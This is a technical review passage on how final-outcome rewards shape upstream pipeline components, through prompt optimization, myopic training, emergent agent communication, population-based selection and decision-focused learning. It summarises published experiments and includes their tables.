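All four algorithms measure the final scores of some candidates and keep the better ones. TextGrad and GEPA add a written diagnosis of what went wrong. Selection by score and written diagnosis fail in different ways.

Selection doesn't require anyone to know why a prompt works. Suppose that under prompt 1 the rewriter sends A half the time, so the pipeline succeeds 60% of the time. Under prompt 2 it sends A one time in ten, and the pipeline succeeds 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80% = 76% of the time. If developers test each prompt on 50 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between the two measured scores is

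√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.76 × 0.24/50) ≈ 0.092

The true difference of 0.16 is 1.74 times the standard error of the measured difference, so under a normal approximation prompt 2 scores higher about 96% of the time. The developers could choose between the prompts without reading any messages or noticing that there are two kinds.

Selection is much less reliable with small samples or small differences. With 3 questions each, prompt 2 scores higher only half the time and lower 19% of the time. Telling a 62% prompt from a 60% prompt with the original 96% reliability would take about 3,600 questions each. Testing both prompts on the same questions, as GEPA does with its small batches, reduces the noise if the same questions are hard with both.

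A winning score also tends to be too high. If developers test 20 prompts on 50 questions each, and all 20 have a true success rate of 60%, the best will score about 73% on average. The developers need fresh questions to estimate the winning prompt's true success rate. In the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, the greedy search lowered the test score on IFBench, a benchmark for following instructions, from 36.9 to 30.4, although it had picked its prompts by validation score. Lucky validation scores could explain the drop, and so could a difference between the validation and test questions.

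Diagnosing failures shortens the search for a better prompt. There are too many possible prompts to try at random, and a pass/fail grade gives very little information about what to try next. A trace might show that every failed query left out the date. GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best test performance, because each run gave the model a lot to read. Most of GEPA's total runs were validation runs, which it used only to choose between candidates.

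But the critic can misdiagnose a failure. In the rewriter example, a critic that reads a wrong answer after message B will also see B's broken grammar and lost nuance. It could easily attribute the error to these and recommend faithful paraphrases, which would make the pipeline worse. Testing on enough questions would usually catch the mistake, but it can't select a prompt that nobody has proposed. If the critic only suggests faithful paraphrases, B never gets into the pool, just as a policy gradient can't teach the rewriter to send B if the rewriter never samples it.

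An example prompt in the appendix of Yuksekgonul and colleagues shows how irrelevant criticism can become. A model correctly counts eight animals in a question, but the criticism that reaches its prompt is about shortening the response so that the function that checks the answer will run faster. The critic has general instructions to give no feedback when a text already works well, but here it received this complaint and had to explain how the prompt could address it. A validation test would discard the resulting change if it hurt accuracy, though a harmless change could get through.

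### Where the gradient analogy breaks down

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients "a metaphor" for this kind of feedback. Their update formula has the form of gradient descent, with the criticism in place of the derivative. In real gradient descent, developers control the size of updates with a learning rate, which they can halve if training becomes unstable, but prompt revisions have no such setting. The optimizer model may change one word or replace the whole text, and a change of one word may alter the component's behaviour more than a new paragraph would.

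Gradients also come with a guarantee that, if the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Noisy estimates such as policy gradients provably point in the right direction, but only on average. No comparable result exists for text feedback. Wang, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this about their own method in *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-Based Agentic Systems*, which is why they accept new prompts only after a validation test.

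The chain rule is also only an analogy in TextGrad. For a continuous message, the effect of the weights on the reward equals dr/dm × dm/dθ exactly. In TextGrad, the criticism of the answer becomes part of the input for criticizing the message, and so on back to the prompt. Even if each step is sensible, the last one may recommend a change that doesn't improve the answer. Feedback also combines differently. Gradients of +0.2 and −0.2 from two questions cancel out, but if one criticism is that queries should be shorter and another is that they should be more detailed, TextGrad concatenates the two and the optimizer model has to resolve the conflict.

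Wang, Alyahya and colleagues argue that text feedback should at least copy one more property of the chain rule. When a step has several inputs, the derivative for one of them depends on the current values of the others. If an output is x × y, its derivative with respect to x is y, so someone who doesn't know y can't tell whether to raise or lower x. The answerer also has two inputs, the rewriter's message and its own instruction. If it replies "unknown", the message may have left out a crucial name, or the instruction may tell the answerer to give up whenever it has any doubt. A critic that sees only the message and the reply will probably attribute the failure to the message.

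Their method, semantic backpropagation, therefore gives the critic all the inputs to a step, its output, and the feedback on that output. If several later steps use the same text, a separate function combines their feedback. They describe TextGrad as a special case that leaves out the step's other inputs. This is true of TextGrad's general formula but less clearly of the program, because the example prompts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues print give the critic the whole exchange with the model, including the question that accompanied the instruction.

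Wang, Alyahya and colleagues tested the parts of their method on LIAR, a set of political statements that the pipeline classifies as lies or not. Five components each analysed one attribute, such as the speaker's party or job, and a sixth combined the analyses. The uncertainties below are standard errors over five runs.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.2% ± 3.2 |
| No feedback to the optimizer model | 66.0% ± 2.8 |
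| Feedback without sibling inputs | 63.2% ± 4.1 |
| No validation test before updates | 49.2% ± 5.0 |

The validation test clearly mattered, since removing it lowered the score by 22 points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The evidence for sibling inputs is weaker. The 8-point drop without them is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance, as could the 5-point drop without any feedback. In these results, selection contributed more than diagnosis, but feedback and validation used the same 50 examples, and diagnosis might matter more on a different task.

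### Instructions that the component reads

Prompt optimization stores what the rewriter has learned in a text that it reads every time it runs. Developers can edit this text or give it to another model. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B, without changes, and the larger model's average score on six tasks rose by 9 points. Optimizing prompts directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12 points. The prompts evidently contained mostly useful advice about the tasks rather than tricks that worked on only one model.

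The algorithm determines what the upstream component receives. Bootstrapped examples give a rewriter messages that led to correct answers, but they don't mention the answerer. Revised instructions can name the downstream goal. For example, GEPA optimized the prompt for a component that writes the second search query in a question-answering pipeline, after the first search has found part of the answer. The original prompt was one line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. The optimized prompt specifies that the query should retrieve documents needed for the final answer that the first search missed. It also includes a warning to "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" and an example in which the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should target the region.

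Whether a component has a goal or only a habit can depend on its prompt as well as its weights. In GEPA's pipeline, an optimizer that selected prompts by final score put a description of the downstream goal in the query writer's prompt. The query writer as deployed is therefore not myopic, even if its weights came from entirely myopic training.

The description of the goal may not drive the model's behaviour, because the same prompt contains concrete tactics, and a model that followed only those might write the same queries. Developers could check by removing the description and keeping the tactics, then doing the reverse. They can't run such a simple experiment on weights, because they can't delete a single sentence from them.

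### Telling the optimizer to preserve a role

An optimizer that can write any instruction can change a component's prompt so much that the component no longer does its job. MASPO, a prompt optimizer for systems of several agents, guards against this by telling its optimizer model that the agent's "core role and responsibilities MUST be preserved". It also gives the model the agent's type and a description of its role.

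Wang, Liu and colleagues tested MASPO on systems including a chain of four agents: a predictor that proposes a solution, a reflector that criticizes it, a second predictor meant to use the criticism to improve the solution, and a second reflector. MASPO revises one agent's prompt at a time. A language model compares the outputs under the new and old prompts, without access to correct answers. The new prompt's score weights the comparison of the agent's own output at 40%, the next agent's output at 40%, and the final answer at 20%. MASPO also collects cases in which the agent's own output improved but a later agent's output didn't, and shows them to the optimizer.

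The instruction to preserve the role probably helps. Language models usually follow a prominent instruction, so the optimizer is unlikely to turn a reflector openly into something else, and the published prompts do keep the original role names. But no later step checks whether the optimizer complied. The paper describes the comparison of the agent's own output as a measure of how well the output meets the constraints of the role. In the printed instructions for maths and reasoning tasks, however, the judge has to decide which output is more likely to help the system reach the correct final answer, so this comparison is another estimate of downstream success. An agent that abandons its role but helps the final answer would score well on all three comparisons.

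In the optimized prompts for maths, the second predictor's duties changed although its name did not. It is meant to improve a solution using the reflector's criticism, but its new prompt calls that material "high-level guidance only" and requires it to derive the solution independently. It is still a predictor and still solves the problem, so the optimizer arguably obeyed its instruction, but the first reflector's criticism now has much less of a purpose. This change may improve accuracy, because a fresh attempt can avoid errors that the first two agents share. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 65.3% to 70.4%, though this gain can't show whether each agent kept to its role. The higher figure is also the best of the 11 weightings that the researchers tried, the worst of which gave 68.3%, so a little of the gain may be luck.

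Developers who want a component to keep its role have to measure how well it fills that role and reject prompts that score too low. In the rewriter example, prompt 1 has an average local score of 0.8 and prompt 2 has 0.72. With a minimum of 0.75, the optimizer would have to reject prompt 2, although it gives better answers. The rewriter would have to send A at least a quarter of the time, which limits the pipeline's success to 70% instead of the 80% possible by always sending B. Such a minimum protects only what the local score measures, and that score can't come from a judge of downstream success.

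## Small experiments that open or close a route

In a working pipeline, developers rarely change one thing at a time, so a better result may have little to do with the reward that reached an early component. Three small experiments avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the learning signal. One from 2016 adds a gradient between agents, one from 2020 adds a selection step on top of ordinary training, and one from 2024 removes a gradient inside a language model. The models are small by current standards, but later researchers have built on the 2016 and 2024 experiments.

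### Gradients between agents

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained groups of simulated agents that shared one reward. Each agent saw only part of the situation, and in most tasks it could send only one bit at a time. The set-up didn't fix what a message meant, so the agents had to invent a code.

The researchers compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), agents treat sending a message as another action. Each agent uses Q-learning, so it learns to predict how much future reward will follow each action or message, and usually picks the one with the highest prediction. The sender receives the team's reward, but no gradient passes between agents. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender passes a continuous number during training, and backpropagation carries the receiver's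 prediction error back to the sender. After training, the number becomes a bit again, 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Both methods used the same network architecture. The experiment tests whether a sender learns better if it also gets derivatives from the receiver. It doesn't compare backpropagation with policy gradients, because RIAL uses Q-learning.

In the first task, a riddle, a warden picks one prisoner at random each day and puts him in a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch or leave it alone, and he can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. The team gets +1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch. With three prisoners and a limit of six days, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL was much faster when all agents shared one network. Its strategy used the switch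 to record whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

With four prisoners and ten days, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible strategies. DIAL with a shared network again did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

The other two tasks used images of handwritten digits. In one, each of two agents saw a red or green digit and could send one bit. The bit could convey either the digit's colour or whether it was odd, and conveying whether it was odd was worth more. RIAL's performance fluctuated around poor solutions. In the other task, each agent had to guess its partner's digit after receiving four bits, one per step, and got no reward until the end. RIAL failed to learn this task. DIAL with a shared network learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal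 performance.

Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's difficulty with a simpler game. Two agents each see a random bit. The first sends a one-bit message, and the second picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number. Until the second agent has learned to use the message, half of all attempts succeed whichever message the first agent sends, so both messages have an estimated value of 0 and the sender has no reason to prefer either. A policy gradient would have the same problem, because the gradient is zero when r(m) is the same for every message.

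DIAL's sender gets more information, namely how the receiver's prediction error would change if the message changed slightly. This depends on what the receiver observed and did. Successes and failures get different multipliers, so they don't cancel. The sender is trained to reduce the receiver's prediction error, so its gradient isn't quite the chain-rule gradient of the reward. DIAL also works only if the output of the receiver's network already depends slightly on the message, as it normally does with random initial weights.

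A continuous number can carry much more than one bit, so DIAL's agents could come to rely during training on fine distinctions that disappear when the number becomes a bit. Foerster and colleagues therefore added random noise to each message and then squashed the result into the range from 0 to 1. In the riddle, messages stayed near the middle of the range without noise, but with noise they split into two clusters, which survive the conversion to bits.

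How much noise DIAL needed depended on the task. With a small amount (a standard deviation of 0.5) in the digit-guessing game, agents that could send four bits, enough to identify ten digits, did at least as well after the conversion as during training. Agents that could send only one bit kept about 70% of their training performance, presumably because they had encoded extra information in the continuous number. Developers who train through a softened version of a discrete interface risk the same loss, especially when the real interface is too narrow for the task.

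Later work has extended DIAL more often than it has repeated the comparison with RIAL. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) applied DIAL with one-bit messages to a simulated computer network under attack. It compared DIAL with QMix instead of RIAL. QMix uses information about the whole network. DIAL did better in some scenarios but was at a greater disadvantage when the agents' monitoring failed more often. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) says in its review of earlier methods that RIAL and DIAL work in small cooperative settings but scale poorly to more complex ones.

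*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) sends gradients through a longer chain, in which one agent's behaviour affects its reputation with a second agent, which in turn affects how a third agent treats it. The learner can't access the other agents' weights, so it fits differentiable models of them to their public behaviour and backpropagates through those models. In principle, developers could do the same with a rented answerer that they can't differentiate, but the rewriter would then also learn from the substitute model's errors.

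A code that works for the receiver may mean nothing to anyone else. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) criticizes RIAL and DIAL for this and proposes a successor meant to produce messages people can understand. The 2016 experiment couldn't measure any such drawback, because its senders had no task other than helping the team.

### Gradients between tokens

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can be seen as a pipeline too. It computes a series of vectors, called hidden states, at each token of a text. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at later tokens use the hidden states of earlier ones. Earlier positions are therefore upstream of later ones, and the interface between them is differentiable. Each position also has a local score, which measures how well it predicts the next token.

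In ordinary training, the loss at a later token sends gradients back to earlier hidden states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked what happens without these gradients. They considered two explanations for why earlier hidden states help later predictions. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at an early position that is useful only later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens, without special preparation.

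Their test is *myopic training*, which puts a stop-gradient on past hidden states. Later positions can still read them, but later losses can't change how earlier positions compute them. To define the result precisely, let ℓᵢ(φ, θ) be the expected loss at position i when past positions use weights φ and the present position uses weights θ. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights that minimizes the sum of ℓᵢ(θ, θ), and so takes both roles into account. Weights φ are myopic if

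φ minimizes Σ ℓᵢ(φ, θ) over θ

Weights are myopic if, given the model's own earlier hidden states, no other weights would do better at the present prediction. The *myopia gap* is the lowest total loss that myopic weights can reach minus the lowest that any weights can reach. The gap can't be negative, and it is small if breadcrumbs are enough.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights under certain conditions, including strong convexity, which doesn't hold for real neural networks. They estimate the gap between myopic and ordinary training by training a model each way and comparing the losses.

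They first built a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the model must output x. If it is on, the model must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if the first layer computes sin(10x) at every position and the second layer adds up the stored values. But sin(10x) is of no use at the position where x arrives, and a model that doesn't store it there must compute ten sines at once when the switch is on.

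| p | Loss with myopic training | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

Wu and colleagues divide the losses by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, yet the ordinary model still learned to prepare it. The researchers also found that a simple linear formula could recover sin(10x) from the ordinary models' hidden states after the first layer. The raw input has almost no linear relation to sin(10x), so the models must have computed it.

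The difference was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| GPT-2 model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Access to past states improves the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94% of that improvement even though its early states were not trained to be useful later. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the last row, a model that reads the same past states but uses all its computation to predict the next token has a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later tokens therefore makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting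 the next one here.

Some tasks need more preparation than ordinary text. On multiplication of four-digit by eight-digit numbers, a model with the GPT-2 architecture got 99% right with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. In another test, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The zeros are trivial to predict, so myopic training does not teach a model to do any other work while processing them. More padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, which suggests that the model was calculating while it processed the zeros. With more padding, the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit pairs fell from 39% to 5%.

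Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million upwards, the myopia gap grew with size. They take this as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2, because they started with models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, then continued with either ordinary or myopic training. Myopic training may disrupt what a model has already learned, and this disruption may be greater in larger models, which could also explain the growing gap. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

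### Newer tests of blocked gradients

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated myopic training with tiny models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a gap more than six times the one in GPT-2. The two experiments used different texts and differed in how strictly they blocked the influence of later losses, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that small models hardly pre-cache. Attention uses some weights to convert past hidden states into a form that later positions can read. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train these weights, while Rofin and colleagues mostly prevented it. The stricter block may account for part of the larger gap.

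The same study identifies a way around the block that Wu and colleagues didn't analyse. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training adjusts the weights to compute a feature that helps predict the next token at position 20, they will tend to compute it at position 5 too. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*. They tested it by giving early and late positions separate weights. On a task where models had to track the most frequent token so far, the feature in early positions was weakest when the researchers blocked both the gradients and the sharing, and stronger when they allowed either one.

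Circuit sharing suggests a risk for pipelines that use one language model for several roles. If the rewriter and the answerer share weights, a stop-gradient on the message doesn't isolate the rewriter, because every update to the answerer also changes the rewriter. These updates could make the rewriter more helpful, though not necessarily, for instance by teaching the shared model which details matter in an answer.

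Rofin and colleagues also examined Google's language model Gemma 2 after it was trained. They estimated which of its features mainly affect later tokens and which mainly affect the next one. Surprisingly, the features that mainly affect later tokens contributed less to a simple predictor of upcoming words. They conclude that future words can be read from hidden states mostly because of breadcrumbs.

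Other researchers have looked for plans inside trained models without changing the gradients. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that some represent a coming word, such as "accountant", early enough to choose "an" over "a". This ability grows with size, though even large models seldom plan far ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found plans that mostly cover the next few tokens. These results are compatible with the trend in Pythia, but they can't show which gradients produced the plans.

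In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) cut the gradient between groups of layers instead of between tokens. They divided language models into two or four blocks and trained each block only on its own prediction of the next token. This is close to a pipeline in which every component has a local score and no outcome reward reaches the early ones.

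With the simplest prediction heads, a model with 125 million weights did worse than with ordinary training, by 0.046 when it had two blocks and by 0.132 when it had four. In the four-block model, the first block predicted almost as well as the whole stack. Each block had learned to make its own prediction but did little to prepare for the next block.

Changing the local score helped somewhat. In a 400-million-weight model with four blocks and stronger heads, the gap fell from 0.075 to 0.062 when the first block also had to predict the token after next. Adding this task to all the early blocks raised the gap to 0.086. A different local score did far worse, because the model could satisfy it by identifying a token's position and source document. So a local score can replace some of the missing downstream signal, but the best score depends on the component's place in the pipeline. Moon and colleagues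 ran each configuration only once, though the improvement from 0.075 to 0.062 is about five times the run-to-run noise they measured.

They also found that the four-block gap shrank as models grew, from 0.132 at 125 million weights to 0.112 at 400 million, whereas the gap in Pythia grew. The results don't conflict, because the blocks and training procedures were different, but there is no basis yet for a general rule that larger models depend more on gradients from downstream.

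### Selection on top of a myopic learner

Blocking gradients makes the learning algorithm myopic, but a learner is usually part of a larger process that also involves choices. Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when that process selects among myopic learners by their later performance. They built two simple "unit tests" in which a learner can improve future results by doing worse now. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

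In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number now and removes the first number's entire variance from the error in the next round. If that variance is greater than 0.25, this reduces total error over time, but a myopic learner should still predict zero.

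The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE on the present reward alone, so it should learn to defect.

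Without an outer loop, the learners in both tests almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner learners still trained only on the present round, and the performance measure was still the loss or reward on a single step. But with large populations, many learners failed by sacrificing present performance for future gains. Failures were more common when selection was more frequent and when populations were larger, since a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner by chance.

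Cooperation appeared even when PBT selected learners after every step, before the consequences of the latest move had shown up. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT picks up a correlation between moves in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit and looks better than its rivals.

To separate this from selection over longer periods, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over several steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one step. They then tried Q-learning on the present reward with no outer loop, and in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. After a switch to defection, only the first defection earns +0.5 and every repeat earns −0.5, so the average reward for defecting soon falls to that for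 cooperating. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, because otherwise Q-learning always learned to defect. Still, it shows that removing future rewards from the update isn't always enough to make a learner behave myopically.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever rival arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both unit tests, this brought the behaviour close to its level without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping eliminated the failures.

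Context swapping didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation in which a recommender predicts which of ten types of article each user will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in that type, and users who get articles they like return more often. PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The recommenders' greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the faster change, because at equal accuracy above 60%, recommenders under PBT caused more change than those without it, though below 60% they caused less.

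With context swapping, PBT caused about as much change as before, and recommenders without PBT learned less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment. The copies start with the same users but diverge over time, so the best recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another. The unit tests don't have this problem because every copy always follows the same simple rules.

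Researchers have since developed theory about models that change their own data, under the name "performative prediction". *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends this theory to cases where the world also changes for unrelated reasons, and analyses when repeated retraining keeps up with the changes. The analysis is relevant to how well a recommender would adapt, but it doesn't test whether selection gives the recommender an incentive to cause the changes.

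### From toy tasks to pipelines

Together, the experiments suggest that a helpful message from the rewriter is weak evidence that the final result shaped it. If the answerer needs something that doesn't improve the rewriter's own score, as in the sine task, a rewriter cut off from downstream gradients probably won't learn to supply it. But if a good paraphrase already contains nearly everything the answerer needs, as good next-token features seem to in GPT-2, the pipeline may work well without any outcome reward for the rewriter. Training the same component with and without the outcome signal would give stronger evidence.

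Developers also can't tell from training code alone whether a component is myopic. Suppose they train several rewriters only on how faithfully they paraphrase. By chance, one still sends message B, the keyword query, 20% of the time, while the others always send A. With the success rates from the earlier example, the pipeline with the unusual rewriter succeeds 48% of the time and the others 40%. Developers who keep the version with the best final accuracy will tend to pick the unusual rewriter, especially if they test on many questions. One such choice exerts only weak pressure, but repeated rounds of copying and retraining, as in PBT, could exert much more. To keep a component myopic, developers would have to check how they choose checkpoints and settings as well as where gradients flow.

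These experiments can prove that an effect is possible, and they make its cause unusually clear, but they can't show how common the effect is in systems that nobody designed to produce it. Foerster and colleagues chose tasks that agents can't solve well without communicating, Wu and colleagues designed the sine task to require pre-caching, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately put the incentive into their unit tests.

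The agents in the 2016 experiment also faced a harder problem than most language-model pipelines do. They had to invent a code from nothing, and no message could earn a reward until the receiver understood it. A language model that writes queries already shares a language with the answerer, so some of its messages will lead to right answers from the start of training. RIAL's failures are therefore a poor guide to whether policy gradients can train a rewriter, and answering that question takes experiments on pipelines that pass real text.

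## Working pipelines whose weights are trained on the final result

The clearest sign that the final result has trained an earlier component is that the component gets worse at its own task while the pipeline's result improves. One example comes from electricity supply, where a grid operator forecasts tomorrow's demand and an optimization program uses the forecast to decide how much electricity to generate each hour. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) trained the forecaster on the cost of the resulting schedule instead of on forecast error.

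### Forecasts trained through a decision

The downstream component here is a program that searches for the cheapest schedule, so backpropagation needs the derivative of a search. Let F(z, θ) be the cost that the program expects from schedule z when the forecaster has weights θ. The program picks the schedule z* that minimizes F, and at a minimum the slope is zero:

∂F/∂z = 0 at z = z*(θ)

A small change in θ moves the minimum, but the slope at the new minimum is zero again. Differentiating this condition gives

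dz*/dθ = −(∂²F/∂z∂θ) / (∂²F/∂z²)

If L is the cost of the schedule under the demand that actually occurred, the chain rule gives dL/dθ = dL/dz* × dz*/dθ. With 24 hours and limits on the schedule, the same reasoning produces a set of linear equations. The method works if the cost has a single minimum that moves smoothly as the forecast changes, but fails if a tiny change in the forecast can make the program jump to a completely different decision.

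Donti and colleagues used more than eight years of data from a real grid, seven for training and the rest for testing. A small neural network predicted each hour's demand from recent demand, temperatures and the calendar. The penalty was 50 for each unit of shortage and 0.5 for each unit of excess, plus a quadratic penalty for any mismatch. Generation could change only by a limited amount from one hour to the next. The researchers compared three ways of training the network.

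| Training target | Forecast error | Cost of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Lowest | Reference |
| Forecast error, weighted by cost | Higher | About 33% lower |
| Cost of the schedule | Higher | 38.6% lower |

The 33% follows from cost training's 8.6% advantage over the weighted version. Weighting achieved most of the saving and is much simpler, because it only gives more weight in training to days on which errors proved expensive. But its results varied widely between runs, and it can be used only if developers can assign a separate cost to each decision.

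An invented example shows how a less accurate forecast can help. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110, and the operator generates exactly what the forecast predicts. We count only the penalties, which are 50 per unit of shortage and 0.5 per unit of excess. A forecast of 100 has a root-mean-square error of 10 and an average penalty of 252.5. A forecast of 110 has a root-mean-square error of about 14 and an average penalty of 5.

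In the real experiment, the program allowed for uncertainty in the forecasts by adding its own safety margin. Donti and colleagues assumed that forecast errors followed a bell curve with a constant spread, although they knew this was false, and training on cost could shift the forecasts to compensate. With a perfect description of the uncertainty, the program would already have found the best schedule, and distorting the forecast could only have made it worse. Their simulated inventory problem supports this explanation. Ordinary training gave the lowest costs when a linear forecaster could represent the true pattern of demand, but when the pattern was nonlinear, the linear forecaster did much better if trained on cost.

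So forecast error and cost conflicted because of the forecaster's limitations. The conflict in the rewriter example differs, because even a perfect paraphrase leads to worse answers than a keyword query.

A third experiment used electricity price forecasts to schedule a battery. Training on cost gave a lower average cost in all four settings, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The results also varied less between runs. In one setting, the average cost fell from 131 to 96 and the spread from 145 to 30. The battery and inventory experiments compare only costs, so only the grid experiment shows the two scores moving in opposite directions.

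A demand forecast that tends to overestimate demand to avoid shortages would mislead anyone else who relies on it, such as an engineer planning maintenance. Donti and colleagues expect that developers will usually train on a weighted mix of accuracy and cost.

Two language models could be connected in a similar way if one sent the other its hidden states instead of text. Backpropagation through the second model would then reach the first without any sampling. But while people can check a demand forecast against the demand that followed, hidden states have no agreed meaning to check, so it would be hard to find out what the first model had sacrificed to improve the final result. Sending text keeps the messages readable, but the policy gradients used to train the first model are noisier.

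### A question-answering pipeline with one shared score

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used policy gradients to train three components on the quality of the final answer. Their method is called MMOA-RAG, and its pipeline has four steps:

1. A query rewriter turns the question into one or more sub-questions.
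2. A fixed search model retrieves ten Wikipedia passages.
3. A selector lists the numbers of the passages that should help.
4. A generator reads those passages and writes the answer.

The rewriter, selector and generator are the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with different prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it to imitate examples for each role. The rewriter's examples came from earlier work on query rewriting, and the generator's were correct answers. For the selector, they used a very loose standard, counting a passage as helpful if it shared any significant word with the question or the correct answer.

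They then used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, which is a common policy gradient method. A critic supplies the baseline, and a cap limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The pipeline runs on a training question, and all three roles receive the F1 score of the final answer as their reward. Each role can also incur a penalty.

| Role | Penalty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | −0.5 | More than four sub-questions |
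| Selector | −1 | Repeated passage numbers or wrong format |
| Generator | −0.5 | Answer too long |

For example, if the rewriter writes six sub-questions and the answer scores 0.8, the rewriter's reward is 0.3 and the other two roles get 0.8 each. Another term penalizes outputs that have become much more probable than they were after the imitation stage, which discourages the roles from moving far from what they imitated. The rewriter therefore learns from more than the answer's score, but none of these terms measures whether its sub-questions match the original question.

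Joint training raised the F1 score on all three test sets. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA need facts from more than one document.

| Test set | After imitation | After joint training | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.7 | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.0 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| AmbigQA | 46.7 | 48.6 | 45.9 |

The middle two columns compare the same pipeline before and after joint training, so they are better evidence about the outcome reward than the lead over other systems. On AmbigQA, the pipeline already led every other system before joint training. One of those systems used reinforcement learning only on its rewriter and scored 46.3 on HotpotQA, two points below MMOA-RAG, but it also lacked a selector.

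The lead over the best rival shrank to between 0.3 and 1.4 points when the researchers tested the trained models with two other search models. The rewriter may have partly adapted to the search model it trained with. Better search also leaves less for a rewriter to fix, and all but one of the methods scored much higher on HotpotQA and AmbigQA with both of the other search models.

Chen, Yan and colleagues also left one role at a time out of the joint training. Training all the roles together gave the best results on every test set. Leaving the selector out of training lowered results the least, and on AmbigQA leaving the generator out lowered them the most. The researchers suggest that the generator learned to ignore unhelpful passages, so it could work with an untrained selector.

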